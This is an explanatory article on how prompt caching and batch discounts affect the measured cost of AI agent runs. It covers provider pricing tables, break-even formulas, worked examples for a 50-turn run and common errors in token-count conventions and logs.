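# Prompt caching and batch discounts in the measured cost of AI agents

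## Why does an AI agent pay for the same text many times?

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI offer two discounts on the use of their large language models. Prompt caching lowers the price of text that the model has processed recently, and batch processing lowers the price of requests that can wait some hours for an answer. Caching matters most for AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task step by step, because an agent sends the model largely the same text at every step. Both discounts also affect cost comparisons between agents. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers test agents, often report dollars per task beside the share of tasks solved, and the dollar figure can depend heavily on whether it includes the discounts.

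### The agent loop

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and continues it. It processes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and providers charge more for each output token than for each input token. The model produces only text, so a program around it, called the harness, builds each prompt, runs the tools the model calls, and determines when to continue.

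Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, walks through an example from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness sends the model its instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's message. The model replies with a request to run a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the model's reply and the file's contents to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool.

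One request to the model, together with its reply, is a turn. All the turns in one complete attempt at a task make up a run. (Bolin uses "turn" more broadly, for everything between a user's message and the agent's final answer, which can take in hundreds of turns in the narrower sense.)

The harness has to resend everything because the model keeps no memory between requests, and each reply depends only on the prompt for that request. If the prompt at turn 30 left out the README, the model would have no record of it. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation history with each request. Anthropic is testing a feature that stores the conversation on its servers so that the harness sends only the new messages. OpenAI has a similar feature. These features reduce network traffic, but the model still needs the earlier text as input. OpenAI bills every earlier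 token as input again, even when its server supplied the history.

### How the input grows

Suppose the first prompt holds F tokens and each turn adds h more. Turn r then sends F + (r − 1)h tokens, and *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) gives the total input X over a run of R turns as

X = RF + R(R − 1)h/2.

The second term grows with the square of the number of turns. The table below shows this growth for a first prompt of 10,000 tokens and 2,000 new tokens per turn, of which the model writes 500 and the tools return 1,500.

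| Turns | Prompt at the last turn | Total input | Total output | Input tokens per output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 500 | 20 |
| 10 | 28,000 | 190,000 | 5,000 | 38 |
| 25 | 58,000 | 850,000 | 12,500 | 68 |
| 50 | 108,000 | 2,950,000 | 25,000 | 118 |
| 100 | 208,000 | 10,900,000 | 50,000 | 218 |

Going from 50 turns to 100 doubles the output and multiplies the input by 3.7. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* also derives how much input rises when a run gets one percent more turns. With the numbers in the table, the increase is about 1.5 percent for a 10-turn run and 1.85 percent for a 50-turn run, and it approaches 2 percent as runs get longer. Input exceeds output just as heavily in real runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) made 312 coding-agent runs in September 2026, which used about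 74 input tokens for each output token.

Text that enters a run early costs more than text that enters late, because the agent pays for it again at every later turn (Kumar and Pandey, *TurnCost*, 2026). A 1,000-token file that the agent opens at turn 2 of a 50-turn run goes to the model 48 times and adds 48,000 tokens to the bill. The same file opened at turn 49 adds 1,000. The agent also pays again for the model's own replies, since output tokens become input tokens on the next turn (*The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, 2026).

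The formula assumes a harness that never shortens the history. If the harness caps the prompt at a fixed size, total input grows in proportion to the number of turns rather than to its square. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) compares the two approaches for an agent that adds 500 tokens per turn. Resending everything uses roughly six times as much input over 100 turns as capping the prompt at 4,000 tokens, and roughly thirteen times as much over 200.

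Most of this input is repeated text. By the end of the 50-turn run in the table, the conversation is 108,000 tokens long, but the harness has sent 2.95 million tokens. The model had already processed about 96 percent of those tokens earlier in the same run.

### What the provider stores

A model must process the whole prompt before it can write the first token of a reply. Most current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers in order. In each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When it processes a later token, it compares that token with the keys of the earlier ones, weights each earlier token by how well it matches, and mixes the values in those proportions. This operation, called attention, is the only way earlier text influences later text. A provider that keeps the keys and values can therefore skip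 computing them again. According to OpenAI's guide to prompt caching, the cache holds these numbers, not the tokens themselves.

Zhang (2026), in *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?*, measured how much time reusing stored keys and values saves, using a small open model on an Apple laptop chip. Processing a 3,774-token document from scratch took 14.7 seconds. Taking one further step with the keys and values already in memory took 0.3 seconds, about fifty times less, and the advantage grew with the length of the document. The model wrote the same text either way over the 24 tokens that Zhang compared. The ratio will be different on a large provider's hardware, so this result doesn't show how large a discount should be. The keys and values for that one short document filled 557 megabytes, which suggests why providers do not keep everything forever.

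A provider can reuse stored keys and values only for a prefix, which is the unbroken stretch of text, starting at the first token, that a prompt shares with an earlier one (*Mirage*, 2026). In the model's lowest layer, a token's key and value depend only on that token and its position. Attention then mixes in information from all the tokens before it, so from the second layer upwards its key and value depend on the entire preceding text. If one word near the beginning changes, every later token gets different keys and values, even though the later words are the same. Tokens before the change keep theirs, because no token draws on anything that comes after it.

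The earlier a prompt differs from the cached text, the more of it the provider has to process. *WavePP* (2026) gives the example of a 100,000-token prompt whose first 90,000 tokens are in the cache, which leaves 10,000 to process. If the first difference moves from position 90,001 to position 100, the provider has to process practically the whole prompt again, however much of the remaining text matches. The provider also can't process two documents separately and join the results, because, as Zhang explains, the second document's keys and values would contain nothing from the first. Researchers have repaired such joins by recomputing some of the tokens, with some loss of accuracy.

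Agents suit this condition well because each prompt is normally the previous prompt with something added at the end. Bolin says Codex does this deliberately. For example, when the working directory changes mid-conversation, the harness appends a message about the change instead of editing the earlier one.

Prompt caching is easy to get wrong. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in PrivateGPT, an open-source program for asking questions about private documents. Its developer put a timestamp, precise to a fraction of a second, at the front of the prompt so that the model would know the time. Every prompt therefore began differently, and nothing after the timestamp could come from the cache. The answers remained correct and no error appeared, so the problem could be noticed only from the bill and the usage figures. The developer fixed it by giving the date without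 the time, which kept the front of the prompt the same all day.

### The terms on the bill

In prompt caching as a commercial service, the provider reuses these stored keys and values and charges less for them than the normal input price. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* divides a request's input into three parts. Cache reads are input tokens the provider takes from the cache. Cache writes are input tokens it adds to the cache. The rest, often very little, is ordinary input that the provider neither reads from the cache nor stores there.

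In the 50-turn example with perfect caching, turn 1 writes 10,000 tokens to the cache. Turn 2 reads those 10,000 and writes the 2,000 new ones. Turn 3 reads 12,000 and writes 2,000, and so on until turn 50 reads 106,000 and writes 2,000. The whole run reads 2,842,000 tokens and writes 108,000. The cache share, which is the fraction of a run's input tokens that are cache reads, is 96 percent here.

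A stored prefix expires if it goes unused for longer than its cache lifetime. Anthropic's lifetime is five minutes by default, with an option of an hour, and OpenAI's recent models keep a prefix for at least thirty minutes. Each use restarts the lifetime at Anthropic, so an agent that works quickly keeps its prefix cached indefinitely, but one that waits ten minutes for software tests to finish may lose it. If the five-minute lifetime runs out just before turn 50 of the example, that turn writes 108,000 tokens to the cache instead of 2,000.

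Batch processing offers a separate discount that doesn't depend on repeated text. The customer submits many requests together, accepts that answers may take hours, and typically pays half price. This suits a job like sorting ten thousand customer reviews overnight. It suits an agent less well, because the harness cannot write the prompt for turn 2 until it has the reply from turn 1. The two discounts can also be hard to combine. Anthropic warns that a cache entry from a batch request would probably expire before the follow-up request ran.

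### Two ways to price a run

The calculated cost of a run depends on how the repeated text is priced. Flat pricing counts every input token at the full input price. Cache-aware pricing prices cache reads, cache writes and other input separately. It also needs the read rate r and the write rate w, which are the prices of a cache read and a cache write divided by the normal input price.

Suppose a single request has 90,000 tokens of cache reads and 10,000 of cache writes, at r = 0.1 and w = 1.25, which are common rates at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Flat pricing charges for all 100,000 tokens, while cache-aware pricing charges for the equivalent of 9,000 + 12,500 = 21,500. Bolin writes that cache hits make the model's work linear in the length of the conversation, which fairly describes how many tokens the provider must process afresh. But the bill still has a part that grows with the square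 of the number of turns, though a much smaller one, because every cache read is charged.

The choice matters most when someone compares agents on both cost and accuracy. According to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, Kapoor and colleagues argued for this kind of comparison in *AI Agents That Matter* (2025). The usual tool is the accuracy–cost frontier, which is the set of agents for which no other agent is both cheaper and at least as accurate. Suppose agent A solves 60 percent of tasks at $1 each, B solves 55 percent at $2, and C solves 70 percent at $3. B is off the frontier because A solves more for less. A and C are on it, and which to buy depends on how much the extra ten percentage points are worth.

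Cache discounts can change which agents are on the frontier because agents differ in their cache share and their balance of input to output. If they didn't, the discount would shrink all their bills in the same proportion and leave the frontier unchanged. For example, two agents might solve equally many tasks with the same model and write equally long replies. One is the 50-turn example, with 2.95 million input tokens and perfect caching. The other sends only 1 million, but its harness puts the time at the top of every prompt, which prevents caching. Flat pricing makes the first agent's input about three times as expensive. Cache-aware pricing, at the rates above, charges the first for the equivalent of about 420,000 tokens and the second for at least the full million, so the second agent becomes the more expensive one and drops off the frontier. Cache-aware pricing can also mislead if someone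 assumes perfect caching for a harness that never achieved it.

Kumar and Pandey find that some studies of how to make agents cheaper compute cost one way and some the other, and that they usually don't say which. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* instead uses output tokens as its main measure, on the grounds that input is much cheaper to process than output is to generate, especially with prefix caching.

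## What do providers charge for cached text?

The examples so far used a read rate of 0.1 and a write rate of 1.25. Anthropic and OpenAI still charge those rates for many models, but cache reads on their newest models cost half or a quarter as much. Across the market, read rates range from under 1 percent to 60 percent of the input price.

The table below gives five providers' pricing rules for cached text. Anthropic's *Pricing* is current to 1 December 2026, Google Cloud's price list to 30 November and OpenAI's caching guide to 23 November. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* dates from 8 September, two days before the company released a cheaper model, V4.1 Flash. That model's price and Alibaba Cloud's rules come from *Prompt Caching* (2026), a comparison by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and tracks their prices.

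| Provider | Read rate | Write rate | Storage fee | Shortest cacheable prompt | Cache lifetime | Automatic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.1 on most models; 0.05 or 0.025 on the newest | 1.25 (5 minutes) or 2 (1 hour) | None | 512 to 4,096 tokens, by model | 5 minutes or 1 hour | No, on request |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.6 and later) | 0.1; 0.05 on four of the newest | 1.25 (30 minutes) or 2.5 (12 hours) | None | 1,024 tokens | At least 30 minutes or 12 hours | Yes |
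| Google | 0.05 on Gemini 4; 0.1 on Gemini 3 | 1; 1.25 on two Gemini 4 models from 12 January 2027 | Only for caches made on request | 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, by model | Not fixed; the customer's choice for caches made on request | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.02 on V4.1 Flash | 1 | None | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.2 automatic; 0.1 on request | 1 automatic; 1.25 on request | None listed | Not listed | 5 minutes on request | Both |

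### How far read rates differ

Anthropic says its read rate is 0.1 "on most models", but it charges less for the ones people are most likely to choose for agents today. The rate is 0.025 for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest public model, for Mythos 5.2, and for the 5.1 versions of both. It is 0.05 for Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 0.1 for all other Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 5 and the small Haiku 5.5. OpenAI has also halved its rate, to 0.05, for both GPT-6.2 models (Astra and Sol) and for the Sol and Terra versions of GPT-6.1.

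The prices in the next table are in dollars per million tokens and come from the providers' price lists and Artificial Analysis as of late November 2026.

| Model | Seller | Ordinary input | Cache read | Read rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 0.43 | 0.0036 | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (peak hours) | DeepSeek | 0.30 | 0.006 | 2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 8.00 | 0.20 | 2.5% |
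| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.00 | 0.20 | 5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 8.00 | 0.40 | 5% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 3.00 | 0.15 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 5.00 | 0.50 | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 10.00 | 1.00 | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 2.00 | 0.20 | 10% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Most hosts | 2.00 | 0.20 | 10% |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 1.40 | 0.26 | 19% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 2.00 | 0.50 | 25% |
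| Qwen3.8 27B | The host with the smallest discount | 0.25 | 0.15 | 60% |

Models rank quite differently by cached input price than by ordinary input price. Fable 5.2 costs nearly six times as much as GLM-5.3 for ordinary input, but less for cache reads. It costs four times as much as Grok 4.7 for ordinary input, but less than half as much for cached input. Fable is still far more expensive for output, at $40 per million tokens compared with $4.40 for GLM-5.3 and $6 for Grok 4.7. But when caching works, an agent's input is mostly cache reads, so comparing these models by ordinary input price means comparing a price that seldom applies.

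The read rate also depends on who runs the model. Developers of open models publish them for others to run, so any company with suitable hardware can sell access. DeepSeek sells cache reads on V4.1 Flash at 2 percent of the input price, while DeepInfra charges 3 percent, Modular 12 percent and Scaleway 20 percent. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* lists V4 Pro at $1.32 per million tokens of ordinary input, the same as DeepSeek's peak price in September, but cache reads at $0.13, where DeepSeek charged $0.044. Two hosts with the same advertised input price can therefore differ threefold in what they charge for cache reads, which make up most of an agent's input.

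Some hosts state a general rate for cached text but charge a different one for particular models. Artificial Analysis gives the default discount at Fireworks, a host of open models, as 50 percent, with exceptions by model. Both Fireworks models in its comparison are exceptions, with cache reads at 10 percent of the normal input price for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 2 percent for V4.1 Flash. Alibaba generally charges 20 percent for automatic caching, but its price for Qwen4 Max works out at 5 percent. A cost calculation is therefore reliable only if it uses the host's price for the specific model.

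### Charges for putting text in the cache

According to OpenAI's guide, a cache write costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price from GPT-5.6 onwards. That figure includes the ordinary input price. The company's announcement, as quoted by a user in the forum thread *Prompt caching returns cached_tokens=0 intermittently*, gives the same multiple. Customers who want the cached text to last 12 hours pay 2.5 times the ordinary input price.

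OpenAI caches prompts by default, so it also charges for cache writes by default. It normally stores the prompt up to the latest user message or tool result. A developer who sends a 5,000-token prompt only once pays 25 percent extra to store text that won't be reused. To avoid this, the developer can switch to OpenAI's explicit mode and mark where each cached prefix should end. The developer can then mark only the part that will recur, or nothing at all.

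Anthropic, by contrast, does not cache by default. A request with no caching instruction gets neither the premium nor the discount, however much of it repeats an earlier request. Anthropic's automatic mode, which the harness must turn on with a single setting, moves the end of the cached prefix forward as the conversation grows. In June 2026 this mode was not available to customers who bought Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, who had to place the cache markers themselves.

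Google has charged nothing extra for cache writes, but Google Cloud lists a write price of 1.25 times the ordinary input price for Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, starting 12 January 2027. It lists no write price for the other two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon.

Google is the only one of these providers that charges for storage. The fee applies to explicit caches, which a developer creates and names in advance, but not to the automatic caching that Google's *Context caching* describes as on by default for Gemini 2.5 and newer models. Storage for Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $4.50 per million tokens per hour. Each reuse of a million stored tokens saves $1.80, the difference between the regular price of $2.00 and the cached price of $0.20, so a customer must reuse the text at least 2.5 times an hour to cover the storage fee. Explicit caching therefore saves money for an agent that takes a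 turn every few seconds, but not for a reference manual that staff consult twice a day.

### How many reuses repay a write

A write premium pays off only if someone reads the text back. Let n be the number of times a prefix is reused after its first appearance. Without caching, the provider charges the full price n + 1 times. With caching, it charges the write rate w once and the read rate r for each reuse. Caching is cheaper when

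w + nr < 1 + n, which gives n > (w − 1)/(1 − r).

| Write | w | r | Value of (w − 1)/(1 − r) | Reuses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 5 minutes, most models | 1.25 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Anthropic, 5 minutes, Fable 5.2 | 1.25 | 0.025 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Anthropic, 1 hour, most models | 2 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 2 |
| Anthropic, 1 hour, Fable 5.2 | 2 | 0.025 | 1.03 | 2 |
| OpenAI, 12 hours, GPT-6.2 | 2.5 | 0.05 | 1.58 | 2 |

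Anthropic's five-minute cache write pays for itself after one reuse and its one-hour write after two, as Anthropic also states. Cheaper reads on the newest models barely change these break-even points, which depend mostly on the extra charge for writing. If a prefix will be reused either once or never, a five-minute write on most Claude models saves money on average when the chance of reuse is above 28 percent.

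Caching saves money only if the text is reused before the cached copy expires, and choosing too short a lifetime can cost more than not caching. If an agent sends the same long document three times, ten minutes apart, to a Claude model with a read rate of 0.1, the document costs 3 times its ordinary input price without caching. With five-minute caching, each copy expires before the next request, so the three writes cost 3 × 1.25 = 3.75. With one-hour caching, one write and two reads cost 2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.2. If the agent sends the document only twice, one-hour caching costs 2.1, and not caching is cheapest at 2.

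In a growing conversation, whether a one-hour cache saves money over a five-minute one depends on when the pause comes. The 50-turn run from the previous section writes 108,000 tokens in all, so one-hour writes add 0.75 × 108,000, or the price of 81,000 ordinary input tokens. If a five-minute cache expires just before turn 25, the provider has to store 56,000 tokens again instead of reading them, which adds the price of 64,400 ordinary input tokens, less than the one-hour writes would have added. If the same pause comes before turn 50, it adds the price of 121,900 tokens, so the one-hour cache would have been cheaper.

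A developer can also pay the premium on every request without saving anything. In Anthropic's example, a prompt begins with long fixed instructions and ends with a block containing the time and the user's message. If the developer marks the end of that block as the end of the cached prefix, Anthropic stores the whole prompt, including the time, which has changed by the next request. Anthropic looks only for prefixes that an earlier request stored, so it finds no match even though the instructions are the same. Every request then costs 1.25 times as much as an uncached one. Moving the marker to the end of the instructions fixes this.

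### Lifetimes and minimum lengths

Each use restarts OpenAI's 30-minute lifetime at no extra charge, as at Anthropic, but a read does not restart the 12-hour lifetime, and the customer must pay for another write to renew it. OpenAI may keep text longer than these minimum lifetimes. During the minimum, a matching prefix qualifies for the read price even if OpenAI's servers have to process the text again, so a faster response is not guaranteed. For models before GPT-5.6, OpenAI guarantees no minimum. Depending on the settings, a prefix typically lasts either 5 to 10 minutes without use, with a limit of an hour, or about 30 minutes, with a limit of a day.

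Google does not publish a lifetime for automatic caching. The programmer Simon Willison points out that this makes the savings impossible to predict, and quotes Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, who put the lifetime at "a few minutes". Customers can avoid this problem by paying the storage fee for an explicit cache, because Google lets them choose any lifetime for it.

The minimum length of text that can be cached varies, even between models from one company. In June 2026 Anthropic's minimum was 512 tokens for Claude Fable 5, 1,024 for Opus 4.8, 2,048 for Opus 4.7 and 4,096 for Haiku 4.5. Tech Dev Notes (2026), which reproduces Google's guide from the same month, gives 4,096 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash and 2,048 for the Gemini 2.5 models. If a prompt is shorter than the minimum, Anthropic processes it at the ordinary price and returns no error.

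This seldom matters to an agent, whose instructions and tool descriptions often exceed the minimum at the first turn. It matters more for short, repeated requests, such as those to a model that grades thousands of answers against one set of criteria. OpenAI works out when it pays to lengthen such a prompt so that it qualifies. If M is the minimum length and the developer sends N requests, padding a shared prefix of L tokens up to M is cheaper when

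L > M(r + (w − r)/N).

With M = 1,024, r = 0.1, w = 1.25 and ten requests, the threshold is about 220 tokens, so a developer with 300 tokens of grading instructions would pay less by adding over 700 tokens of worked examples. With unlimited requests, the threshold falls to about 102 tokens, and padding a shorter prompt never saves money.

### Long prompts and peak hours

Some providers raise all their token prices once a prompt passes a certain length, and cached tokens count towards that length. Claude Haiku 5.5 has the steepest increase. For prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, Anthropic charges $0.10 per million tokens for ordinary input and $0.01 for cache reads. For longer prompts, both prices are five times higher, at $0.50 and $0.05, and apply to the entire request. The read rate stays at 0.1 times the ordinary input price. In the 50-turn example, only the last four prompts exceed 100,000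 tokens, but on Haiku 5.5 they would account for about 41 percent of the run's input cost.

Google doubles its input and cache prices for Gemini 3.1 Pro when a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens, which takes cache reads from $0.20 to $0.40. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a threshold of 272,000 tokens for that model, above which input and cache prices also double and the output price rises by half. OpenAI's price table of 27 September had separate columns for long prompts, but its table of 21 November has only one price per model, so the company may have dropped the surcharge. Google lists no surcharge for Gemini 4, and Anthropic charges the same rate per token up to a million tokens on its other recent models.

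DeepSeek charges half as much for everything outside its peak hours, which in September 2026 were 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC from Monday to Friday, working hours in Beijing. Yotta Labs (2026), a company that sells computing for AI, gives the off-peak price of V4.1 Flash as $0.15 per million tokens of ordinary input and $0.003 for cache reads, compared with $0.30 and $0.006 at peak. Cache reads therefore cost 2 percent of the ordinary input price at any hour. A cost figure for a DeepSeek model is hard to reproduce without knowing the time of the run or which price applied.

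Other surcharges raise the prices of ordinary input, cache reads and cache writes by the same factor, so they increase the bill without changing r or w. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI add 10 percent on recent models when a customer restricts processing to a region, and both charge more for faster replies.

### How the prices got here

Prompt caching became a common commercial offer in August 2024. Early that month, DeepSeek switched it on for all its customers, who didn't have to change their programs. Willison noted at the time that the price was $0.014 per million cached tokens. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* from that year lists an ordinary input price of $0.14, so reading cached tokens cost 10 percent of the ordinary price. Anthropic launched its version in mid-August, charging 1.25 times the ordinary input price to write to the cache and 0.1 times to read from it. It still applies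 those rates to most models.

Google's early price was higher. The forum post *Peculiar Pricing of Context Caching and Potential Plans for Prefix Caching Support* lists cache reads on Gemini 1.5 Pro at $0.31 per million tokens, 25 percent of the $1.25 price for ordinary input, plus a storage fee of $4.50 per million tokens per hour. Gemini 2.5 introduced automatic caching without the storage fee. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Models now support implicit caching* gives the minimum for Gemini 2.5 Flash as 1,024 tokens, and by June 2026 that minimum had doubled to 2,048.

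OpenAI has changed its cache pricing the most. In October 2024 it halved the input price for cached text on GPT-4o and charged nothing for cache writes, according to an older version of its guide. The read rate fell to 25 percent of the normal input price with GPT-4.1 and had reached 10 percent by GPT-5.2. OpenAI kept that rate for GPT-5.6 but added a write charge, then lowered the read rate to 5 percent for its newest models.

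The table uses the 50-turn example to show how much these steps were worth. For each set of OpenAI's terms, it gives the number of ordinary input tokens that would cost the same as the run's 2,842,000 cache reads and 108,000 cache writes.

| Terms | Read rate | Write rate | Equivalent ordinary input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | – | – | 2,950,000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.5 | 1 | 1,529,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 392,200 |
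| GPT-5.6 | 0.1 | 1.25 | 419,200 |
| GPT-6.2 | 0.05 | 1.25 | 277,100 |

The write charge added about 7 percent to the input cost of such a run, and the later cut in the read rate reduced that cost by a third. As reads get cheaper, the tokens an agent sends for the first time make up a larger share of the input cost. The 108,000 written tokens cost almost as much as the 2.8 million cached ones on the GPT-6.2 terms, and nearly twice as much at Fable 5.2's read rate of 0.025.

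The price of cached input can also rise faster than the advertised price. In June 2026 DeepSeek charged $0.435 per million tokens of ordinary input for V4 Pro and $0.003625 for cache reads, or 0.8 percent of the ordinary price. By 8 September the peak prices were $1.32 and $0.044, about three times as much for ordinary input and twelve times as much for cache reads.

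## How is the cost of an agent run worked out?

The cost of an agent run is the sum of its uncached input, cache reads, cache writes and output, each multiplied by its own price. Let U, K and W be the numbers of uncached, read and written input tokens, and O the number of output tokens. If ordinary input costs p per token and output costs q, then

cost = p(U + rK + wW) + qO.

Every input token is counted in exactly one of U, K and W. Flat pricing sets r and w to 1, so the calculation requires only the sum U + K + W. A batch discount multiplies the whole cost by another factor, usually one half.

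The cost calculation for some runs needs extra terms. *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026), a benchmark of office work with documents, spreadsheets and databases, priced Anthropic's five-minute and one-hour cache writes separately. Providers also charge for some of the tools they run themselves. Anthropic's price guide of October 2025 lists web searches at $10 per 1,000, plus the cost of the tokens in the search results.

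If the price per token depends on prompt length, the formula has to be applied to each turn separately. Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, studied when an agent running on a cheap model should consult a more expensive one. Their expensive model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has a surcharge for prompts over 200,000 tokens, so they priced every call individually. A run's token totals don't show whether any single prompt crossed the threshold.

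### Run A

Run A is the 50-turn example from the earlier sections. It starts with 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 per turn, 500 of which the model writes. At Anthropic's rates for Claude Opus 5, input costs $5 per million tokens and output costs $25, with r = 0.1 and w = 1.25.

Under flat pricing, the run's 2.95 million input tokens cost 2.95 × $5 = $14.75 and its 25,000 output tokens cost 0.025 × $25 = $0.625, for a total of $15.38.

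For cache-aware pricing, suppose again that caching works perfectly, which gives a cache share of 96 percent.

| Part of the run | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 0 | $5.00 | $0.000 |
| Cache reads | 2,842,000 | $0.50 | $1.421 |
| Cache writes | 108,000 | $6.25 | $0.675 |
| Output | 25,000 | $25.00 | $0.625 |
| Total | | | $2.721 |

The run costs $2.72, less than a fifth of the flat cost. Output accounts for 23 percent of this cost, up from 4 percent of the flat cost. Cache writes are under 4 percent of the input tokens but a quarter of the cost, so an error in a small token count can change the total a lot.

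The gap between the two methods widens as the run goes on.

| Turn | Cache reads | Cache writes | Cache-aware cost (cents) | Flat cost (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10,000 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 3.0 | 7.25 |
| 25 | 56,000 | 2,000 | 5.3 | 30.25 |
| 50 | 106,000 | 2,000 | 7.8 | 55.25 |

The first turn costs more with caching because of the write premium. By the last turn, flat pricing gives a cost seven times too high.

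### What a lower cache share costs

When the agent reads fewer input tokens from the cache, the total depends on how the provider bills the rest. The provider may charge for them as ordinary input, or store them in the cache and charge the write rate. The table gives both totals for run A.

| Cache share | Cache reads | Total if the rest is ordinary input | Total if the rest is cache writes |
|---|---|---|---|
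| 0% | 0 | $15.38 | $19.06 |
| 50% | 1,475,000 | $8.74 | $10.58 |
| 90% | 2,655,000 | $3.43 | $3.80 |
| 96% | 2,842,000 | $2.59 | $2.72 |

An agent that pays to store every prompt but never reads one back has a cache share of zero and spends 24 percent more than the flat price, so the flat price is not an upper limit on the cost.

Each additional percentage point of cache share lowers the cost by the same amount, about 17 cents in the last column, which is a larger fraction of the total when the total is small. Assuming a cache share of 90 percent for run A, when the true figure is 96, overstates its cost by 40 percent.

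Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did a similar calculation for their 312 coding-agent runs, which used cheaper models. At Claude Opus 5's prices, those runs' 1.86 billion input tokens and 25.1 million output tokens would cost $9,939 without caching and $2,397 with 90 percent of the input cached. They priced the other 10 percent as ordinary input. If Anthropic charged its five-minute cache-write rate for those 186 million tokens, the cached total would rise by about $230, or 10 percent. They present the calculation as a test of how much prices matter, since Opus 5 would have taken a different number of turns and produced different text.

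### What counts as input

Providers return token counts with each reply, and most cost calculations start from those counts. OpenAI and Anthropic use similar names for different quantities. OpenAI's input count covers all the input, and a separate field gives the number of those tokens that came from the cache. Anthropic's input count leaves out cache reads and writes, so the total input is the sum of three fields. Added up over its 50 turns, run A would produce these records:

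| Quantity | OpenAI's convention | Anthropic's convention |
|---|---|---|
| Input count | 2,950,000 | 0 |
| Cache reads | 2,842,000, already in the input count | 2,842,000, on top of the input count |
| Cache writes | 108,000, already in the input count | 108,000, on top of the input count |
| Output | 25,000 | 25,000 |

A web search example in Anthropic's guide has an `input_tokens` count of 105, along with 7,123 tokens read from the cache and 7,345 written to it. The model's total input was therefore 14,573 tokens, of which `input_tokens` covers less than 1 percent. Google follows OpenAI's convention of including cached tokens in the prompt count, so Sowietzki and colleagues subtracted them before applying the full input price.

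The simplest program multiplies the input count by the input price and adds the cost of the output. On an OpenAI-style record of run A, it gives $15.38, the flat price. On an Anthropic-style record, it counts no input and gives $0.63, the cost of the output alone. The same work would look about 25 times cheaper at the second provider.

More careful programs can also get the count wrong if they apply one provider's rule to the other's records. Adding cache reads and writes to the input count is correct for Anthropic's records, but on an OpenAI-style record it gives 5.9 million input tokens instead of 2.95 million.

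| What the program does with run A | Result | Compared with $2.72 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds cached tokens to a count that already includes them | $17.47 | 6.4 times |
| Prices OpenAI's whole input count at the full rate | $15.38 | 5.7 times |
| Prices cache writes as ordinary input | $2.59 | 5% too low |
| Leaves cache writes out | $2.05 | 25% too low |
| Uses only Anthropic's input and output counts | $0.63 | 77% too low |

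The opposite mistake is to subtract cache reads from Anthropic's input count, which gives −2,842,000 uncached input tokens and a total run cost of −$11.49. The double count is harder to notice than a negative cost, because $17.47 looks plausible to someone who expects a figure near the flat price.

Software between the agent and the provider often converts the token counts, so the model's name does not show which convention applies. LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets programs call many providers' models in one format, converts all counts to OpenAI's convention. Its sample record has 2,006 prompt tokens, of which 1,920 came from the cache, leaving 86 at the full price. Sentry, whose software monitors other programs, also defines cached input as part of total input, so a developer who sends it Anthropic's raw figures can report more cached input than total input.

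Conversions can also be inconsistent. Portkey runs a gateway, a service that passes requests on to many providers. According to a fix to its code, the prompt count for an Anthropic model included cached tokens when the request went through Amazon Bedrock, but excluded them when it went through Anthropic's own service or Google's Vertex AI. For run A, the same field would have been 2.95 million through Bedrock and zero through the other two.

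The calculation also depends on whether the output count already includes reasoning tokens, which a model produces while working out its answer. Sowietzki and colleagues' records listed these tokens separately from the other output. Their calculations matched the logged costs when they added reasoning tokens to the output count, but not when they assumed the count already included them. In their test on software bugs, leaving out reasoning tokens would have understated the cost of running Gemini 3.1 Pro alone by about a quarter.

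### Faults in agents' own logs

Even with the right convention, the figures in a log can be wrong. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka took most of their costs for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from the usage report it prints at the end of a run. One run stalled, so they turned to its log of individual requests. That log repeated each message whenever the agent saved the conversation again, and it showed zero cache writes for every request.

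They counted each message identifier once so that the repeats didn't inflate the total. If an agent saved the whole conversation after every turn and someone added up all the entries for run A, the first turn would be counted 50 times, the second 49 times and so on. The total would come to $60.10, which is 22 times the true cost.

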